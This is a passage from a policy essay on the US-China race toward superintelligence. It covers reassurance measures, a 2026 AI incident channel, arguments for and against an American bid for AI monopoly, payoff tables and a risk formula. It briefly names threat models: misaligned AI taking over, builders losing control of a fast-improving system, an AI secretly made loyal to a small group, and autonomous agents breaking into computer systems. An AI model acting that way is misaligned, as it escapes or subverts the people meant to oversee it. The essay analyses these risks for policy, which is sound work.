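Sharing the benefits of AI reassures a rival only if the rival believes the sharing will continue once the leader no longer needs its goodwill. Patell and Guest suggest that diplomats emphasise uses such as eradicating diseases, where American progress would help everyone. The United States could not take back a vaccine recipe it had shared, but it can cut off access to American models, as it did for foreign users of Anthropic's best models in June 2026. It could make the sharing irreversible by handing over model weights, but that would also share its power.

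Keeping capabilities roughly balanced requires less faith in the leader's motives, but the rival must believe that it can measure the leader's progress and would notice an attempt to pull ahead. Patell and Guest mention a proposal for chips with built-in mechanisms that could limit how AI systems use them, though its designers say the technology may take several years to develop. The leader would also have to give up most of its lead. Balance is also risky, because in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, competitors neglect safety most when their capabilities are close.

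Under the "Rideout" strategy of RAND analysts Frelinger and Mueller, a rival must believe that an attack on the American AI industry would fail and that the United States could counter the rival's AI-enabled weapons. It doesn't have to trust the United States. The strategy draws on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to avoid disaster however AI develops, and its leaders to keep as many options as possible. They do not offer the strategy as a way to win the race or slow it down.

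A leading state's resilience makes attacking it less attractive but does not reduce the fear that would motivate an attack. Chinese resilience would do more to calm China, because its leaders could then expect their country to survive coming second. American officials might not welcome a more resilient China, but the Cold War was more stable when both sides could survive a first strike.

Mazarr wants mutual restraint instead of threats of sabotage. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They might also work together against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it meant to subjugate others. A rival could accept this if it believed that AI would advance gradually, with no sudden leap that left it helpless. Mazarr admits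 that the situation could change if a single decisive threshold became apparent.

His pledge would require more of the side that is behind, which would give up its means of stopping the leader while the leader kept its advantage. He also wants the United States to keep investing so that it does not fall decisively behind. If China does the same, the race continues, though perhaps with less fear of an attack.

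### What the United States and China have done

The two governments have so far relied on diplomacy, which requires much less of them than any of these measures. At the Geneva talks in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Attendees told the *Los Angeles Times* that the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a capability "as being a trap". In November 2024, Biden and Xi still agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

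Interest revived in 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. After Trump visited Beijing in May, China announced that the two countries had agreed to talk about AI, but CBS News noted that the White House had not confirmed the agreement. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held a first dialogue on AI as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

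The next day, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a separate communication channel for AI incidents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the next exchange was due by November.

The two sides described the dialogue differently. Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", and claimed that China agreed. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of possible protocols for uncontrollable AI agents and for keeping cyber and biological weapons away from non-state groups. Xi stressed that AI must stay under human control. A Chinese spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" and wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US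 AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump also said that Xi liked the term "super intelligence", but China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

In a November speech, Bessent said the United States and China were still setting up the channel. He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A few days later, the United States restricted the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. China's commerce ministry said this violated understandings between the two leaders, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

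Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not take major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this agreement. China's account of the meeting mentioned human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

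On 20 November Trump said that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but gave no details. In Shenzhen the same week, he had rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. As of late November, neither government had explained how the military agreement would work or who would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It is unclear whether the exchange planned for November took place as a separate meeting. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December.

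By Patell and Guest's standards, almost all of this is cheap talk, because neither side would lose much by going back on it. They still see some value in diplomacy, because repeated meetings give each side evidence of whether the other's aims have changed, which helps a little with the type-shift problem. Governments could also use the meetings to negotiate commitments that they would lose more by breaking. The chip rule showed that a rival also has to judge whether a president's promise binds the rest of his government as well as his successors. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, said that different American agencies have "different practices" and that China was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted.

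### What an incident channel can and cannot do

A channel is most useful after an accident. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has published a warning that governments could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for deliberate escalation. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that the two governments might notify each other when an autonomous AI agent breaks into computer systems in either country. They would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be to require notification. Kyle Chan of Brookings gives the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

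Suppose an American AI agent disables a Chinese hospital, and Beijing thinks there is a 30% chance that the attack was deliberate. Washington would certainly call to explain an accident. If Beijing thinks Washington would make the same call after half of all deliberate attacks, the call lowers its estimate to about 18%. If it thinks Washington would always claim an accident, the call changes nothing. Technical records that are hard to forge would reassure Beijing more than a call.

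Reassurance also depends on how quickly a state can explain an incident. After the Hugging Face attack became public, OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents. If the victim had been a Chinese hospital, the US government might have had nothing useful to say during that time.

The channel can't remove the fear of a permanent loss of power. If China believes the United States is about to gain a decisive advantage, an honest report about a runaway agent won't change that belief. Better communication may even confirm that the Americans are as far ahead as China feared. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is still close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. Bessent, who announced the military understanding, also insisted that American laboratories must keep their technological advantage.

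Some safety measures don't require either side to trust the other. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls one approach "AI safety in parallel", according to CBS News. Each country would make its own AI safer for its own security, whatever the other does. This could prevent some of the accidents that a communication channel is meant to explain, but China might fear a well-controlled American superintelligence more than an unreliable one.

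### Does reassurance give too much away?

Patell and Guest argue that restraint is in America's interest because a preventive war would be extremely costly even if the United States won. Critics may object that the United States has no reason to reassure an adversary at its own expense, but Patell and Guest reply that it has to give up only the ability to trample others, which a restrained government would not use anyway. They also point out that at times during the Cold War the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning a nuclear war.

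That only partly answers the objection. China could exaggerate its fears to win further concessions, and Patell and Guest do not settle how to keep such demands reasonable. Some of their measures would also give rivals time to catch up. For instance, they suggest that an escrow could last for a fixed period, during which other countries might develop their own AI and restore some balance. American officials who believe the deterrence model would see this as helping an ambitious rival overtake them.

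How much a state risks by reassuring a rival depends on the measure it chooses. If China turned out to be ambitious, the United States could still defend itself after promising not to strike first, but it could not recover the full value of chips or model weights it had handed over. It therefore makes sense to begin with commitments that would do little harm if China exploited them. But China has the least reason to believe these commitments, because an aggressive American government could make them with just as little risk.

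## Is a bid for monopoly more dangerous than going without one?

If no promise can fully reassure a rival, a state that bids for an AI monopoly has to accept some danger during the bid. Supporters of a bid can admit this and still argue that a world of competing AI projects would be worse. Opponents reply that the bid would cause the disasters it was meant to prevent.

### The charge that a bid defeats itself

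In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman start from two beliefs held by people who want to race. The first is that superintelligence would give whoever built it a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments know this, act rationally and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman don't claim that either belief is true. They argue that anyone who holds both should be against racing:

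1. A slow improvement would not give one state a decisive advantage, because rivals could keep up or interfere. The new system would have to improve extremely fast, and it would have to defeat nuclear deterrence.
2. A rival that expected this would have reason to attack the project, or steal from it, before it was finished.
3. Such fast improvement would leave the builders little time to learn how to control the system, and methods that worked on weaker systems might fail. If they lost control, they would face something stronger than any army.
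4. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could use the system against their own government. A hurried and secret project would make this harder for the public to prevent.
5. A state that wants to survive should therefore prefer that nobody builds superintelligence.

These steps show that the danger grows with the prize, but not that it outweighs it. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing looks sensible. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cared only about national survival would go ahead, despite a 10% risk to all of humanity. It would stop only if it could lower the risk from China to below 10%, for instance through a verifiable treaty. So whether a bid for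 monopoly is more dangerous than going without one depends heavily on whether rivals can agree to hold back.

### What if rivals disbelieve, cannot act or are deterred?

Katzke and Futerman consider and reject three ways a project might avoid a serious risk of war. Rivals might not realise that superintelligence matters, but then the United States would have no race to win. The project might stay secret, but its construction, electricity use and supply chains would probably reveal it. Rivals might hold off because they expected to win themselves, but they would expect that only if they were close behind, which would leave the leader no spare time for safety.

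Rendall and colleagues' answer about disbelief is too quick, because a government might want to finish before its rival takes superintelligence seriously, or might fear that the rival will start later. The rival's disbelief would then be an opportunity, though perhaps a brief one, since a government that announces a national race for superintelligence also tells its rivals to take it seriously. Rendall and colleagues add that officials who dismiss superintelligence are more likely to neglect the danger of losing control of it.

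Katzke and Futerman argue that if spies can steal from the project, rivals will keep pace, and if they can't, rivals may attack. This leaves out a rival that believes in the danger but has no good way to steal from the project or stop it. China is probably not such a rival, because it has capable spies and nuclear weapons. Even if it were, only the risk of war would go away. The builders could still lose control of their system or use it to seize power at home.

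Deterrence is the most serious problem for the argument. The United States might respond to a Chinese strike on its data centres with nuclear retaliation as bad for China as American domination. Katzke and Futerman accept this, but they think China might gamble on keeping the war limited. They cite a war game about a race to superintelligence in which players who had fallen behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. RAND's analysts think preventive war is unlikely.

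However, deterrence also limits what a bid can achieve. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons will still protect China from an American superintelligence, China has less reason to attack, but the United States would not gain the power to stop China from building its own. The conditions that make a bid least likely to provoke a war therefore also make it least likely to work. The exception is if American nuclear weapons deter China until the project is finished, and superintelligence then disarms China. A successful bid would probably need this sequence, which requires China's leaders to foresee being disarmed and still decide not to act.

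### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma?

Some people who accept that a race would be dangerous still think it is unavoidable. They see a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman see a trust dilemma, their name for the kind of coordination problem in which each state races only because it doubts that the other will hold back. They illustrate this with the following payoffs to a state:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
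|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **State races** | 2 | 1 |

If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p to the state, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better if p is above one ninth, or about 11%. On these numbers, a state needs very little trust in its rival, and fairly unreliable inspections would be enough.

The result is sensitive to the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 9, the state would need to be at least 50% sure that its rival would hold back. If it were worth more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma and no amount of trust would justify restraint. If being left behind were worth −10 instead of 0, with the other payoffs at their original values, the threshold would be about 58%.

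Katzke and Futerman place a low value on being the only state to race, because that state could still provoke a war, lose control of its system or lose its democracy. Someone who thinks a careful American project would probably succeed might value it much more highly. The two sides model the race as different games because they disagree about what winning would be worth.

They also disagree about inspections. Vaynman and Volpe think arms control for AI is nearly hopeless. Katzke and Futerman apply the same pair's earlier research to superintelligence and are more hopeful, because a project to build it would need the very largest data centres, which outsiders can see, and no country's economy relies on it yet. They concede that inspection would become harder if developers could split the work among many small sites or do it with far less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect better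 algorithms to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run. An agreement based on counting large data centres might therefore work for some years, but it would not last indefinitely.

### Does holding back change what the rival does?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind. Each state gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then reduce two of these payoffs.

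They lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because it could end in catastrophe in several ways. Misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend, could take over. The people who control AGI could misuse it, or fear of AGI could lead to a preventive war. Rapid change could break down one institution after another, and people could gradually hand power to AI systems even if each system did what its owner wanted. Solving alignment, the technical problem of making AI act as its makers or users intend, would prevent only the takeover by misaligned AI.

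The value of racing alone is lowered from 4 to 3 because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. A decisive advantage might depend on the size of the lead. If AI progresses through a series of levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Theft and sabotage would make such a large lead hard to get.

After these changes, a state gets 3 whether or not it races if its rival holds back. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore never the worse choice under these payoffs. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that human extinction may be much worse than losing to a rival. If so, a mutual race could be worth less than 0, and a state would then do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

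Their argument otherwise depends on a state's ability to influence its rival. If China would race 90% of the time when the United States did, racing would be worth 1.2 to the United States (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1). Holding back would be worth more if it lowered the chance of China racing below 60%. This calculation treats their numbers as exact, though they meant them mainly to rank the outcomes.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a state's restraint to have some effect on its rival, because racing may convince the rival that it has to race too. They also argued in 2025 that no real race had begun, since governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers moved between countries and many models were open. That evidence is weaker now that the US government has restricted foreign access to some American models. They take no position on what a state should do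 if it were certain its rival would race no matter what. Many supporters of a bid think the United States is in this situation.

### The case for going ahead

If several developers can build a dangerous system, the least cautious of them may decide what happens to everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten developers each have a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that their system is safe. If their judgements are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one goes ahead with an unsafe system, compared with 5% for a single developer. Rendall and colleagues mention the curse as a reason to fear a race, but it is also a good reason to want an AI monopoly.

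A lead might also give a state more time for safety work, as Aschenbrenner argues. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a related argument for speed: researchers can learn more about controlling advanced AI once they have advanced systems to study, and these systems can do part of the research. They reply that a race leaves less time to study each generation before the next one replaces it. Safety tests are also of little use to a developer that can't risk stopping when the results are bad. A state could stop if it already had a large and secure lead, but it might not while it was still competing for one.

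The same tension appears in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), a blog essay on whether one AI system or many will dominate. If there is going to be only one, its makers have to align it correctly at the first attempt, so it matters a great deal that the people who know how to do this finish first. This gives a careful developer a strong reason to race. But a race favours careless developers, because safety work takes time, and if one of them wins, no second system will exist to make up for its mistake.

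Sarah Kreps argues for speed because she thinks a long uncertain period before AGI would be dangerous. In work with colleagues, she compares that period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She also hopes that AGI would make crises safer by forecasting how each side would react to the other's moves.

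Shortening a dangerous period lowers the total risk only if the yearly risk doesn't rise too much. For example, a 1% yearly chance of catastrophic war amounts to about an 18% chance over 20 years. If a faster race shortened the period to five years, the total risk would be lower as long as the yearly risk stayed below about 4%.

In another chapter of the same collection, Miles Brundage gives reasons to think that speed would raise the yearly risk. AI companies once held back new models for many months, but by 2025 they were describing outside safety tests that lasted days or weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their published policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. The United States and the Soviet Union also had years to develop hotlines and the idea of mutual deterrence, whereas AI could change the balance of power between states in weeks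 or months.

Kreps wants countries to treat AGI as shared infrastructure, not as a "secret weapon for whoever gets there first". She acknowledges that a country that opened up while its rival stayed secretive might fall behind. She also assumes governments can see roughly how their rivals are doing, for example from published test results and the amount of computing power those rivals use. A bid for monopoly would make both sides more secretive, so it would probably lengthen the period of uncertainty she fears, or at least make it worse.

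### Would one Western project be safer than several?

A government could try to make its bid safer by merging the companies that are now racing one another. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note, examines this idea. A single project would end the race among Western companies and could combine their chips. That might increase the West's lead over China and allow a pause just before AI passed human level, when safety work would be especially valuable.

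The gain from a monopoly might be smaller than it looks. Teams inside a single project could still compete, and regulation could slow several companies without merging them. Competitors also have reasons to expose one another's mistakes and advertise their own safety research, and a single project would lose these benefits.

If the United States merged its AI projects, China could respond by merging its own. Suppose the United States would reach AGI in 36 months and China in 42. If a merger cut the American time to 30 months, the lead would grow from six months to twelve. If China then merged its projects and also saved six months, the lead would return to six, and both countries would have six months less to prepare. Forethought adds that China might blockade Taiwan to slow the American project down, or try harder to steal from it. The project's model weights would probably be easier to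 protect in one place, but also a more tempting target. And if the government had created the project to beat China, politicians might find it harder to justify a pause, even with a larger lead.

Forethought is very unsure whether a merger would be good, but guesses that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate so much power. If a single project worked closely with one president, there would be no competitor skilled enough to discover that someone had secretly made its AI loyal to a small group. Laws could impose checks, but an extremely powerful project might ignore them. *AI centralization and the one ring* argues that several projects would remove much of this worry, though even three could work together to hold power.

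Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests a less exclusive arrangement in case AGI leads to a world government. A coalition of democratic governments would run the first AGI project under temporary rules. Countries outside it would get large benefits and credible assurances that the coalition would not violate their sovereignty later. This would spread power more widely than an American project would, but China would still be outside, and would have to trust a coalition that might soon be stronger than everyone else and whose permanent rules did not yet exist.

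### Comparing the risks

Rendall and colleagues name three risks of a race to superintelligence: a rival may win it, it may cause a war, and humans may lose control of AI altogether. Rendall wrote the paper with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, so it doesn't independently support their earlier argument. But any comparison between making a bid for monopoly and going without one should include all three risks.

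Count a nuclear war, a permanent loss of control over AI and a lasting tyranny all as catastrophes. The comparison then needs five probabilities:

- t is the chance of a catastrophe during the bid.
- s is the chance that the bid succeeds, if there is no catastrophe first.
- r0 is the risk of catastrophe if nobody makes a bid.
- r1 is the risk that remains after a bid succeeds.
- r2 is the risk that remains after a bid fails.

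The bid makes a catastrophe less likely only if

t + (1 − t)[s·r1 + (1 − s)·r2] < r0.

The first term is the danger during the bid, and the rest is the danger afterwards, which matters only if the world survives the bid.

Suppose the risk is 20% without a bid (r0), 2% after a successful bid (r1) and 25% after a failed bid (r2), because failure leaves rivals more frightened and hostile. If the bid has an even chance of success, the average risk afterwards is 13.5%, so the bid reduces the total risk only if the risk from the attempt itself (t) is below about 7.5%. If the chance of success is only 20%, the average risk afterwards is 20.4%, so the bid would increase the total risk even if the attempt were perfectly safe.

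These numbers are only illustrative. Changing one at a time gives the following results:

| Change to the example | Highest t at which the bid helps |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5% |
| Chance of success 80% | 14% |
| Chance of success 20% | The bid never helps |
| Risk after success 10% | 3% |
| Risk after failure 20% | 10% |
| Risk without a bid 27.5% | 16% |
| Risk without a bid 12.5% | The bid never helps |

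A limit of 7.5% is low. Delaney's estimates, discussed earlier, imply a 42% chance that China would seriously disrupt American AI. If one in six such cases ended in catastrophe, t would be 7% before counting accidents caused by haste. People who think a preventive war is very unlikely would put t much lower.

The two camps also disagree about r1. Supporters of a bid expect the winner to have time to make its AI safe and the power to stop reckless competitors. Katzke and Futerman expect a winner that has rushed to build superintelligence to be in great danger of losing control of it or becoming a dictatorship, so they would reject a value of 2%. Critics also doubt that s is as high as one half, because rivals can steal and sabotage.

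The formula treats every catastrophe as equally bad, which not everyone would accept. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could rebuild, while an uncontrolled superintelligence might leave nobody. Someone who cared most about extinction might accept a higher risk of war during the bid if the bid greatly reduced the risk of losing control of AI. But they should also be especially worried about a hurried project. Katzke and Futerman recall that when the physicist Arthur Compton considered whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, he thought Nazi slavery preferable to "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

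The most important disagreement is probably about r0, which depends on what rivals would do if nobody made a bid. Suppose the risk is 30% if they race and 5% if they hold back. If there is a 60% chance that they race, r0 is 20%, as in the example. Supporters of a bid might put the chance at 90%, which makes r0 27.5% and allows t to be as high as 16%. Critics might put it at 30%, which makes r0 12.5%, so even a completely safe attempt would not be worth making.

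Countries can also reduce the risk without a bid for monopoly. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make unauthorized use of nuclear weapons harder. Rendall and colleagues propose sharing solutions to AI alignment in the same way, since no country gains if its rival loses control of superintelligence. If such measures reduced the risk without a bid to below 13.5% and left the other numbers unchanged, the case for the bid in this example would disappear. Supporters of a bid could answer that shared safety research would also make a monopoly safer, and that it wouldn't stop a government that wanted to use AI for conquest.
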